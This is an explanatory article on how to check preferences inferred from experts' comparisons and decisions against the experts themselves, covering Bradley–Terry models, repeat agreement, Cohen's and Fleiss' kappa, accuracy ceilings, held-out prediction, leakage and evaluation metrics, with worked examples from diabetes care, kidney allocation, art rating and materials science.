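# Checking inferred expert preferences against experts: held-out prediction, blinded ratings, silent deployment and randomised trials

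## What is being checked, and against what

Preference inference is a branch of machine learning that estimates what a person favours from their comparisons, ratings or recorded decisions. When the person is an expert, such as a physician who sets drug doses, developers can turn these *inferred preferences* into recommendations for new cases. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give the usual motive in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. People find it hard to write down exactly what they want a machine to aim at, so researchers try to learn the aim from human behaviour.

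An estimate of experts' preferences can be wrong, and often there is no answer key to check it against. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a dataset of scenarios in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, and contrasts them with medical question sets. Each question in those sets has a known answer, while triage decisions often have no right one. Researchers therefore check the estimate by going back to the experts or by following what happens to the patients. These checks measure different things, so a system can pass one and fail another.

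### Two kinds of data, two products

Some of the data come from asking experts directly. An endocrinologist looks at two treatment plans for the same patient and says which is better, or rates each plan from 1 to 5. Comparisons are popular because people find it far easier to state a preference than to give calibrated scores, which mean the same thing from one case to the next, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out. The researcher also knows exactly which alternatives the expert saw. However, the setting is artificial, since no patient depends on the answer.

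The other source is the record of ordinary work, such as prescriptions, ventilator settings and referrals. These decisions had real consequences, but the record doesn't show the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues treat both comparisons and recorded decisions as choices from a set of options. The set is explicit in a comparison, but for a recorded decision the researcher has to assume it, and a wrong assumption can make the inference wrong. If a hospital pharmacy does not stock a drug, for example, its absence from the prescriptions can look as if doctors dislike it. The record also lacks the reasons for each decision. *Patient preferences for HIV/AIDS therapy*, which concerns patients' choices rather than doctors', makes the general point that observed decisions show how people decide but not why.

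Developers can use either kind of data to build a reward function or a policy. A *reward function* gives each option or outcome a score, with higher scores for those that are more preferred. For insulin treatment, it might add a point for every hour that blood sugar stays in the target range and subtract fifty for a dangerous low. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as raising the dose by two units if the morning reading is above a certain level. A computer can work out a policy from a reward function and a model of how patients respond to treatment. Developers can also skip the reward function and train a policy directly to copy the expert's decisions.

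Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied it to intensive-care records to infer the reward functions that clinicians have in mind when they wean patients off a ventilator or dose sedatives. The method relies on a strong assumption, stated in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, that the clinicians' past actions encode a coherent reward and that the records cover enough of their decisions. But clinicians vary in skill, and the same clinician performs better on some days than on others.

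Even perfect records would not settle what an expert prefers. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) note in *Value Alignment Verification* that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy. In the extreme case, a function that scores everything zero makes any behaviour optimal. *Smart Imitator*, a method for learning from clinical decisions of uneven quality, searches the possible functions for one that best reflects the differences between better and worse clinicians' policies. The choice matters because functions that agree on every recorded case can still lead to different advice on a new one.

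Brown and colleagues also offer an exact definition of what a check would ideally establish. Let $R$ be the human's reward function and $\pi$ the machine's policy. The policy is aligned to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ if, for every situation $s$,

$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest expected total score that any policy could achieve from that situation onward, and $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total under the machine's policy, both measured by the human's own scoring function $R$. When $\epsilon = 0$, the match is exact. A working physician usually cannot write down $R$, so nobody can compute either value, and researchers have to study the question indirectly, through choices, judgments and outcomes.

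### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning comparisons into scores takes a statistical model, and the standard one dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability of preferring A to B the logistic function of their score difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose treatment plans A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A and B differ by 1, so the model predicts that the expert will prefer A to B about 73% of the time. A and C differ by 2, which gives about 88%. For two plans with equal scores, the model predicts 50%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives an equivalent form in which each option has a positive strength $p = e^{r}$ and A wins with probability $p_A/(p_A + p_B)$. The strengths of A and B are then about 7.39 and 2.72, which again gives 73%.

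To fit the model, the researcher collects many comparisons and finds the scores that make the observed answers most probable. If an expert picked A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best estimate of the score difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or roughly 1. In practice the score is usually a function of each option's features, so the fitted model can also score options that no expert has compared.

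Predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 12 means nothing by itself. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises against reading a learned score as an absolute utility. It recommends testing accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, the behaviour that the scores produce downstream, and calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the options it gives a 73% chance of being preferred are preferred about 73% of the time.

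The model also assumes that the odds of a person's choices multiply along a chain, which can be false. Under the model, if the odds are 2.72 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, they must be 7.39 to 1 for A over C. But an expert might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time, perhaps because a different feature stands out in each pairing. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern. If the three pairs come up equally often, the best fit gives all three plans the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, although the expert is fairly predictable. Pukdee and colleagues show that, in general, training settles on the closest probabilities the model can express, with closeness weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The prediction for a rare pair can therefore be badly wrong with little effect on the overall fit.

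Recorded decisions need a choice model that handles more than two options. The one Jeon and colleagues use gives option $c$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta r_c}$, where $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring option. With $\beta = 1$ and all three plans available, the expert chooses A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. If A was never available, B's share rises to 73%, and a researcher who wrongly assumes that A was available will conclude that the expert dislikes the highest-scoring plan.

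### Four things "what experts want" can mean

Even with a perfect model of choice, an evaluator would have to specify which choices, made under what conditions, count as the expert's preference. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what behaviour shows), informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and well informed), interests, and values. For checking recommendations against experts, four meanings of "preference" matter most: what experts chose, what they would choose in a new case, what they would endorse on seeing the alternatives, and what achieves the outcome they aim at.

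An invented case shows how much these can differ. A family doctor sees a man with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar has stayed above target for a year on two kinds of tablet. The appointment lasts ten minutes. She chooses to renew the tablets and book a review in three months, and only those choices enter the record.

The next week, a patient with the same readings comes to a longer appointment, with a nurse available to teach injecting. The doctor starts the patient on once-daily insulin. A model that had learned only from the doctor's ten-minute appointments would have predicted another prescription renewal.

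A colleague later shows her a written list of options for the first man. It includes a weekly injection of a different drug that seldom causes low blood sugar by itself. She had not thought of this option, but she endorses it by saying she would choose it over both the tablets and the insulin.

She aimed throughout to bring his blood sugar into range without dangerous lows. It turns out he has been skipping his evening tablets. A single combined tablet each morning would have met that aim more simply than anything she chose, would have chosen or endorsed.

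In medicine, the first of these gaps is called therapeutic inertia. *Current barriers to initiating insulin therapy in individuals with type 2 diabetes* describes it as the failure to adjust treatment in good time when a patient misses the treatment goals. Its causes include fear of low blood sugar, the apparent complexity of insulin regimens and short consultations. *Clinical inertia in the treatment of heart failure* suggests that physicians overrate the care they already deliver, so they may not notice their own inertia. A system trained on records of their decisions would learn to delay treatment as though doctors preferred it.

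Economists have met the same problem. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. It identifies five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and trade-offs between the present and the future. At least three apply to the doctor's case. Renewing a prescription is close to a passive choice, insulin is complicated, and the harm from high blood sugar is years away while low blood sugar can occur the same night. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align an AI system with human values.

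The other meanings have problems too, so one of them should not automatically replace past choice. Endorsement depends on who draws up the list of alternatives and what they tell the expert about each. Gabriel makes a related point about informed preferences. To identify them, someone must apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, and the exercise is then no longer purely empirical. The outcome an expert aims at usually covers several things at once. Doctors differ on how much extra risk of low blood sugar is worth a given improvement in average blood sugar, and so do patients. That weighting is itself a preference, and measuring outcomes cannot supply it.

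### The designs

Six experimental designs test inferred preferences or the recommendations built on them. They differ in what they compare, who sees the recommendation, and whether it can affect anyone.

Held-out prediction compares the model's predictions with expert choices that the researchers withheld from training. Experts do not see the model's recommendations, and patients are not affected by them. Even an ideal model would score below 100%, because experts do not always repeat their own answers.

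In a blinded rating study, experts judge the system's recommendations alongside options chosen by people, without knowing which are which. If the cases are past or invented, the ratings don't affect anyone's care.

A delegation test compares how willing an expert is to hand a decision to the system with how willing they are to hand it to someone else, such as a colleague. The expert sees how each candidate decided a set of example cases. When the test uses written scenarios, the expert's answer affects no one.

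Silent deployment runs the system on live cases and compares its output with what staff decide or with what then happens to the patient. Those staff never see the output, so it cannot influence care.

A study of observed use compares a displayed recommendation with what the expert does after reading it. The recommendation may therefore help or harm real patients.

A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or whole wards by chance to care with or without the system, and compares the results. Clinicians in the group with the system normally see its recommendations, and the trial aims to measure how these affect patients.

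Held-out prediction and silent deployment mainly test inferred preferences against what experts choose. Ratings and delegation tests compare them with what experts endorse, and observed use compares them with what experts accept while treating a patient. A randomised trial usually measures outcomes, and a system might improve them even if it was built on wrong inferences about doctors' preferences. It might also add nothing even if it copied the doctors accurately.

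### Old cases and new ones, judges and users

A *retrospective* test uses cases that experts have already decided. It is quick and harmless, but the developers may have adjusted the system to those same cases, knowingly or not. A *prospective* test uses new cases as they arrive, under a plan fixed beforehand. This guards against after-the-fact adjustment and shows how the system handles change, such as when a clinic begins to see older patients than those in the training data.

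In medicine, testing usually moves from stored data to live trials. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, describe a sequence of computer-only evaluation, silent evaluation, small-scale live use, large comparative studies and then monitoring. They use "live" only for evaluations in which the decisions directly affect patients' care.

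"Prospective" is used much more loosely. *Prospective Human Validation of Artificial Intelligence Interventions in Cardiology*, a survey of published studies, applies the term to comparisons of a system's output with expert or gold-standard decisions, pilot projects in real care, and randomised trials. Only the last two can involve changes to a patient's treatment. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* distinguishes studies by whether clinicians can see the system's output. A study that hides the output from them can reveal missing data, delays and excessive alerts, but testing whether the system improves decisions or health requires a later study that shows it to them.

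Experts also take part in two roles. As *judges* they assess a finished recommendation, usually with time to think and no responsibility for the patient. As *users* they have the patient in front of them and are responsible for what happens. Users have more at stake when they agree, but their responses are harder to interpret. The recommendation may have shaped their view (an effect called anchoring), and they may refuse it because the computer is slow or the patient dislikes needles. Vasey and colleagues therefore count users as study participants and say researchers should collect data about them. Their checklist includes how often users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its advice, and whether the advice changed their minds.

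## How consistent experts are with themselves and with each other

Researchers need to measure how consistently experts repeat their own choices before they can judge a model that predicts those choices. Suppose a model correctly predicts 85% of a physician's choices between treatment plans. If the physician would make all the same choices on seeing the plans again a month later, the 15% that the model missed are due to faults in the model. But if the physician would repeat only 85% of the choices, there may be nothing left for the model to learn.

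*Repeat agreement* is how often an expert gives the same answer when shown the same case again. To measure it, researchers mix earlier cases in with new ones, usually with the two options on swapped sides so that the expert doesn't recognise them. The gap between showings matters because an expert who remembers the first answer may repeat it. Recorded decisions rarely allow this measurement, since no patient comes back in exactly the same state.

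*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes assessing the people who supply preference data by asking them the same questions again, which avoids hiring outside experts. This works for catching carelessness, but it doesn't establish competence, since a doctor who always picked the cheaper drug would have perfect repeat agreement.

### Agreement between experts, and kappa

*Agreement between experts* is how often different experts give the same answer to the same case. The raw percentage can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, if two doctors sort the same 100 referrals and each marks ten as urgent, they agree on 86 of the 100 even if they have only three urgent referrals in common.

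Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept their own overall frequency of answers but ignored the cases. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Two doctors who each mark 10% of referrals as urgent at random will agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is $(0.86 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.22. If each doctor marked half the referrals as urgent, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

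In *PairPref* (2026), a test set for AI assistants that remember their users' preferences, two people checked whether 200 pairs of test items were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was exactly 0, because someone who accepts every pair gives no evidence that they can spot a bad one.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, as *PAN 2* (2026) explains when describing its own human ratings. Each case is scored by the share of rater pairs that agree. If five experts split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, so the case scores 0.6. The average score over all cases replaces $p_o$, and $p_e$ is calculated from how often each answer appears across all the ratings. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

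Labels such as "good" or "poor" for particular values of kappa are unreliable because kappa depends on how common each answer is. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns against such universal cut-offs. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting confidence intervals and looking at where people disagree. The intervals can be wide. If an expert repeats 85% of answers on 30 re-asked cases, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

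### The accuracy ceiling

Repeat agreement limits how accurate any model can be. The simplest derivation assumes that an expert has a usual answer to every pair of options and departs from it at a constant *flip rate* $e$, independently each time. Two answers to the same pair match if the expert flips neither or both, so repeat agreement is

$$R = (1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

The best possible model always predicts the expert's usual answer, so it is right with probability $1-e$, the *accuracy ceiling*. If $R$ is 85%, $e$ is about 8% and the ceiling is about 92%. A model can therefore match an expert's answers more often than the expert repeats them, because the model's prediction stays the same while both of the expert's answers can vary.

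Real experts flip more often on some pairs than on others. Suppose an expert is certain about 70% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 30%. The certain choices always match on repetition, as do half of the random ones, so repeat agreement is again $70\% + 15\% = 85\%$. But the best possible model now predicts every certain choice and half of the random ones, so the ceiling is only 85%.

These two cases are the extremes. For each pair $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability of the expert's usual answer, and let $d_i = 2p_i - 1$, which runs from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for certainty. Writing an overline for the average over all pairs, repeat agreement and the ceiling $C$ are

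$$R = \frac{1 + \overline{d^2}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1 + \overline{d}}{2}.$$

A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so $C$ is at least $R$. And the average of a set of numbers is never larger than the square root of their average square, so

$$R \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2R - 1}}{2}.$$

The lower limit applies when every pair is either certain or a coin flip, and the upper limit when all pairs are equally uncertain.

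| Repeat agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 85% | 85% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 97% |

If experts may also answer "tie", the lower limit still holds and the upper one rises slightly.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of chatbot users, shows why the range matters. Its 87 participants chose between replies that drew on their personal details and replies that did not. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same reply in 51 (68%). Agreement was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first called one reply much better and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it only slightly better, so the flip rate was evidently not constant. The researchers trained a model that predicted the strong preferences with 72.8%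 accuracy. With repeat agreement of 74%, that accuracy should be compared with a ceiling somewhere between 74% and 85% rather than with 100%, and 46 pairs are too few to narrow that range.

Researchers have to ask about the same pairs many times to find where in the range the ceiling falls, and using only a few repeats introduces its own error. If an expert chooses at random between two options three times, the more common answer makes up at least two thirds of the total, and 75% on average, although the true figure is 50%, so the ceiling looks higher than it is. Inoshita (2026) studied this problem in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, using short texts with emotion labels from about three people each. With seven categories of emotion, the estimated lowest possible error ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. Most datasets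 contain too few repeats to support a claim that a model has reached the human limit.

### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

Some of the most thorough repeat testing comes from research on who should receive a donated kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two invented patients should get the only kidney available. The patients differed in features such as years of life to be gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependants. Each session contained 60 questions, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled. The researchers meant three to be easy and three to divide opinion.

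The respondents were members of the public recruited through the survey site Prolific, not transplant doctors, and their answers had no real consequences. The analysis covers the people who answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first of two studies and 52 in the second. Boerstler and colleagues say that doctors or kidney patients might be more or less unstable in their answers, or unstable for different reasons.

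Stability here is the share of times a person made their own more frequent choice on a repeated pair. In the first study, only one pair truly divided opinion, and stability on it was 90%. In the second, stability was above 99% for the easy pairs and 86–88% for the divisive ones, and only five of the 52 people made the same choice every time on every repeated pair.

These figures correspond to the accuracy ceiling for a pair, which is higher than repeat agreement. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time, at random, will give the same answer on two occasions only 76% of the time.

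Rushing does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the divisive pairs, they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice than over answers that matched it. People were also inconsistent more often when a Bradley–Terry model of their own other answers gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for inferring preferences, because close calls are the most informative about how a person trades one feature against another.

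Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73–75% of the time. This comparison understates how much individuals differ, because each within-person model was fitted to one session's answers, while the models used to compare different people were fitted to all their sessions. When the researchers replaced the participants' answers with those of a fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed only 88–89% of the time, so more than half of the apparent instability between sessions came from fitting models to so few answers.

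A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 members of the public who completed three to five sessions. On average they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models were less accurate for people with unstable answers, and the errors for these people grew over time. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over the sessions and consider fewer features, while others varied without any clear direction. The accuracy ceiling treats all such variation as noise. But if an expert has learned something or reconsidered, the later answer may be the better guide, and a model that predicts the earlier answers well is out of date.

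Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, used data from the same research group to test whether each person needs a separate model, comparing individual models with one model of the whole group. With the algorithm XGBoost, the individual models averaged 91.9% accuracy on the first dataset and the group model 91.5%. On the second dataset, the group model was ahead, with 90.9% against 89.9%. With two other algorithms, the individual models were ahead by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Sheraz and colleagues conclude that individual models perform better, but the differences are small enough that the group model would do for many purposes. The group model had far more answers to learn from, and people probably agree on many of the randomly generated pairs.

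### Comparisons and ratings from the same art experts

How researchers ask the question also affects agreement. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting from fine-arts academies, five for each of three types of painting, and gave each group of five the same 50 paintings. The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs of the paintings on the same five criteria, with ties allowed.

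The five experts in a group agreed with each other more when comparing pairs than when giving ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. To compare single judgments, the researchers turned the ratings into a win, loss or tie for each of the same pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for the direct comparisons, with all five experts agreeing on 42% of pairs. For the converted ratings, kappa was 0.306 and all five agreed on 29% of pairs. One reason for the lower agreement on ratings is that people use a rating scale differently, and these experts' average ratings ranged from 2.3 to 3.65.

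The order of the tasks weakens the result. Every expert rated the paintings before comparing them, so they already knew the paintings when they made the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some effect of familiarity may remain. The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time, against seven for the ratings. Even with the better method, specialists in the same field still disagreed a lot, with a kappa of 0.373.

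The experts also differed in how consistent they were with themselves. Each saw 30 pairs a second time, and repeat agreement ranged from 78% to 93%. By the limits above, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is between 78% and 88% for the least consistent expert and between 93% and 97% for the most consistent. A model that was 87% accurate could therefore be near the ceiling for the least consistent expert but well below it for the most consistent.

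### Ten physicists and a numerical score

When experts disagree with a formula, they may be making mistakes or they may know something the formula leaves out. A November 2026 materials-science study of flat bands, a feature of some crystals, shows how to tell which. Electrons in a crystal can have only certain energies, which physicists plot as curves, or bands, against the electrons' momentum. Where a band is nearly flat and close to the Fermi level, roughly the highest energy that electrons occupy, electrons interact strongly, which can lead to magnetism or unusual superconductivity.

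Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, wrote a numerical score for flatness that measures the width of the narrowest band that stays within 0.2 electronvolts of the Fermi level along at least half of the plotted path. Ten researchers trained in materials science or condensed-matter physics then judged the same 200 pairs of band diagrams without seeing the score, picking one structure from each pair or declaring a tie.

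The majority and the score favoured the same structure in 83.4% of the 193 pairs where neither had a tie. On average, two experts agreed with each other on 86.5% of pairs. The question was what lay behind the remaining disagreement with the score. If each expert simply followed the score and made random errors, two experts with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ would disagree whenever exactly one of them erred, which happens at a rate of

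$$e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1).$$

Two experts who each depart from the score 20% of the time should therefore disagree with each other on 32% of pairs. If they depart from it for the same reason, they will do so on the same pairs and disagree less. Of the 45 pairings of the ten experts, 44 disagreed less than the formula predicts.

That count is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose everyone follows the score on half of the pairs, which are easy, and guesses on the other half, which are hard. Each expert then departs from the score 25% of the time, and the formula gives 37.5% disagreement. Two experts would actually disagree on only 25% of pairs, even though all they share beyond the score is difficulty with the same pairs.

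To deal with this, Okabe and colleagues first grouped the pairs by how far apart the two structures' scores were, a rough measure of difficulty, and applied the formula within each group. Observed disagreement was still about 7.5 to 8.4 percentage points below the prediction. They then simulated 400 sets of votes by experts with no shared criterion. In the simulations, agreement with the score could fall to 50% on a hard pair, as it would with guessing, but no lower. The average shortfall was 3.6 points, and no simulation reached the 7.5 points found with the same grouping in the real data. At least 44 of the 45 pairings fell below the prediction in 4–9% of simulations, so the size of the shortfall is stronger evidence than the number of pairings below the prediction. On six pairs in the real data, at least eight experts expressed a preference and at least 80% of those experts went against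 the score. The simulations produced 0.48 such pairs on average and never more than four.

This is good evidence that the experts shared a criterion missing from the score, but part of that criterion may have come from the researchers. The diagrams showed bands up to 0.4 electronvolts from the Fermi level, twice the distance the score covers. For a larger set of votes, collected for training, voters were told to favour flat regions "ideally isolated from other bands", and the score does not measure isolation either.

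That training set held 3,504 votes, mostly one per pair. The researchers estimated a flip rate of 5%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. Since 21% of the votes went against the score, flips could account for only a fraction of the disagreement. Their model is a Bradley–Terry model with random reversals added. It already allows for experts varying on close calls, so the 5% covers only reversals beyond that and does not imply a ceiling of 95%. The researchers also inferred the rate from the pattern of votes, without asking anyone twice. In a check with artificially reversed labels, the method returned 3.5% when the true rate was 5%, and 28% when it was 20%.

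### The guided generator and its single rater

Okabe and colleagues next fitted a reward function to the votes and used it to steer a program that generates new crystal structures. From each random starting point, they produced one structure with steering and one without. A rater compared the two band diagrams without knowing which was which, choosing the steered structure 150 times and the unsteered one 81 times, and calling 98 comparisons ties. Excluding ties, the steered structures won 65% of comparisons (95% interval 59% to 71%). If each tie counts as half a win, the figure is 60.5%. The steered structure had the better numerical score in 57% of the same comparisons.

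The 65% comes from a reward function fitted only to the 1,172 votes that passed quality control. An earlier version fitted to all 3,504 votes won 54.7%, which is not clearly better than chance. The team registered the quality-controlled version as the main comparison before evaluating it, so they did not pick it after seeing the result.

The only rater was a physicist who was also an author of the study. The interval from 59% to 71% reflects only the limited number of crystal pairs. More votes from the same person would narrow it, but wouldn't show how much another expert's verdicts would differ. The rater gave the same verdict both times on all 13 repeated comparisons where they made a choice each time. This is some evidence of consistency, but not much, since a rater who repeats their verdict 80% of the time would match on all 13 about one time in 18. The team had already found ten experts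 for the 200 pairs. If even three of them had rated the generated structures, the study would have shown whether other experts shared the preference for the steered ones.

### One expert, a panel or a majority

The accuracy ceiling also depends on whose answers the model is meant to match. If experts share the same usual answers but each independently gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, two of them agree on 82% of pairs. A perfect model of their shared view matches any one of them on 90% of pairs and the majority of five on 99%, because a majority vote cancels most individual slips. A model can therefore exceed the agreement rate between two experts, although researchers often present that rate as a ceiling.

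In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded images against a reference explanation. On average, any two of them gave the same grade 58% of the time, while an automated judge matched the majority grade 68% of the time. The judge's figure was higher because the majority grade is steadier than one person's grade, not because the judge was better than the humans. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore uses one reference level for doing as well as a typical rater and another for predicting the average of many raters.

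A steadier target can hide real differences between people, as one of the kidney pairs shows. One patient had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The other had waited three years and had no elderly dependants, but stood to gain 20 years of life rather than the first patient's 10. Over all sessions and participants, the first patient received 53% of the choices, yet individuals made their own usual choice 86% of the time. Most had a fairly firm view, but they disagreed with each other. A model of the group could be right about this pair at most 53% of the time, and its designers might wrongly conclude that people were undecided. Sheraz and colleagues' individual and group models had similar overall accuracy, but this does not show whether they do equally well on pairs like this one, because a large number of easy pairs can outweigh such pairs in the average.

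In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012), 19 medicinal chemists also picked promising compounds much more consistently with their own earlier picks than with each other's. One chemist liked molecules with one or two separate rings and avoided certain fused three-ring systems, and another did the reverse. Averaging their preferences would rate both kinds of molecule as middling, which doesn't match either chemist's view.

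Quality control can determine the choice of target without anyone noticing. In the flat-band study, the quality-controlled votes excluded experts who agreed with others less than 75% of the time over at least 30 comparisons, which removed one person. Such a rule catches careless voters, but it would also remove a careful expert with an unusual view, making the profession look more unanimous than it is. A majority label also hides disagreement, because votes of six to four and ten to none produce the same label.

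Whose judgement a tool should match depends on what its recommendations are for. A tool that drafts one doctor's prescriptions should match that doctor, and its developers need to know how often the doctor makes the same choice when given the same case again. For a hospital-wide dosing protocol, a panel is a better target, but the developers should keep the vote shares so that ward staff don't mistake a split vote for a consensus.

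## Predicting choices the model has not seen

The easiest way to check a model of experts' preferences is held-out prediction, which tests whether the model can predict choices that the developers kept out of its training data. How to interpret the result depends on which choices they held out and how they score the predictions.

### The procedure

Suppose ten endocrinologists have each compared 100 pairs of treatment plans. The researchers divide the 1,000 answers into three parts. They fit the model to the largest part, perhaps 800 answers. They use the second part, the validation set, to choose between versions of the model. They then test how well the chosen version predicts the doctors' answers in the third part, the test set.

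The researchers should use the test set only once. Suppose it holds 100 answers and they try 20 versions of the model on it, each of which would be right 70% of the time in the long run. Luck typically moves each score four or five points away from 70%. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about 78%, and reporting that figure would overstate that version's accuracy by about eight points.

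When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead. In the fivefold version, they split the data into five parts, train the model on four and predict the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. They then average the five scores.

### What each split tests

Dividing the answers at random tests the model on *new pairs*, but both plans in a test pair may have appeared in training against other plans. If the doctors preferred A to B and B to C, a model can predict A over C without learning what makes a plan good. To test *new items*, researchers keep every comparison involving certain plans out of training, so the model has to rely on features such as dose and side effects. Holding out all of some doctors' answers tests *new experts*. Training on older choices and testing on *later dates* shows whether the model still predicts well after changes in patients,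 drugs and opinion. A tool for newly hired doctors needs the new-expert test, even if it scores well on new pairs.

Leakage is the passage of information from the test set into training. It can happen when researchers show experts the same pair twice to measure repeat agreement. If one showing is in training and the other is in the test set, the model can reproduce the memorised answer. If a fifth of the test pairs also appear in training, and the model predicts 90% of those and 65% of the rest correctly, its reported accuracy will be 70%. Near-duplicates have a similar effect, such as two molecules that differ by one atom or two successive hours of the same patient's care. Researchers can prevent this leakage by keeping all showings of a pair, or all hours of a patient's care, on the same side of the split.

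With recorded decisions, leakage can also occur when the model's inputs include consequences of the decision it is predicting. For example, nurses may schedule extra blood-sugar checks after a doctor decides on insulin. If those checks are among the inputs, the model can use them to predict the decision.

Testing a model on new cases doesn't show that it can predict experts' choices if the labels came from another source. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) trained models to predict which of two replies to a counselling client is better, and tested them on 3,291 client messages held back from training. However, the labels came from GPT-4o's ratings of the replies, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap in those ratings. The models predicted about 98% of the test labels. Two professional psychotherapists who judged 200 of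 the pairs agreed with each other on 87%, and with GPT-4o's labels on 92% and 85%. The 98% therefore measures how well the models copy GPT-4o on clear-cut pairs, and is weak evidence of how well they would predict a therapist's choices.

### Accuracy, AUROC, log loss and calibration

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are right. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the others. If doctors leave the insulin dose unchanged at 90% of visits, a rule that always predicts no change is 90% accurate.

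*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that problem. For comparisons, it is the probability that the model rates the left-hand option's chances higher in a randomly chosen pair where the expert chose left than in one where the expert chose right. A perfect ranking scores 1. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does a rule that always gives the same answer, however common that answer is.

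An AUROC is easy to misread as the percentage of correct predictions. One existing model that Zhang and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.740 but an accuracy of 69%. The AUROC is usually higher because it is based on how a model ranks pairs of cases. Models make most of their errors on close calls, and a model that misclassifies a close call often still ranks it correctly against a clear one.

Neither accuracy nor AUROC measures whether the model's confidence is justified. Under the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying every score difference by ten changes a 73% prediction to 99.995% but leaves both measures unchanged.

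*Log loss* does take the model's confidence into account. The loss for each case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the expert chose, and these losses are averaged. A probability of 73% gives a loss of 0.31, 50% gives 0.69, and 0.005% gives about 10. A few confident mistakes or mistyped answers can therefore dominate the average. The average is also hard to interpret alone, because even a perfect model of an expert who chooses at random between two options would have a log loss of 0.69.

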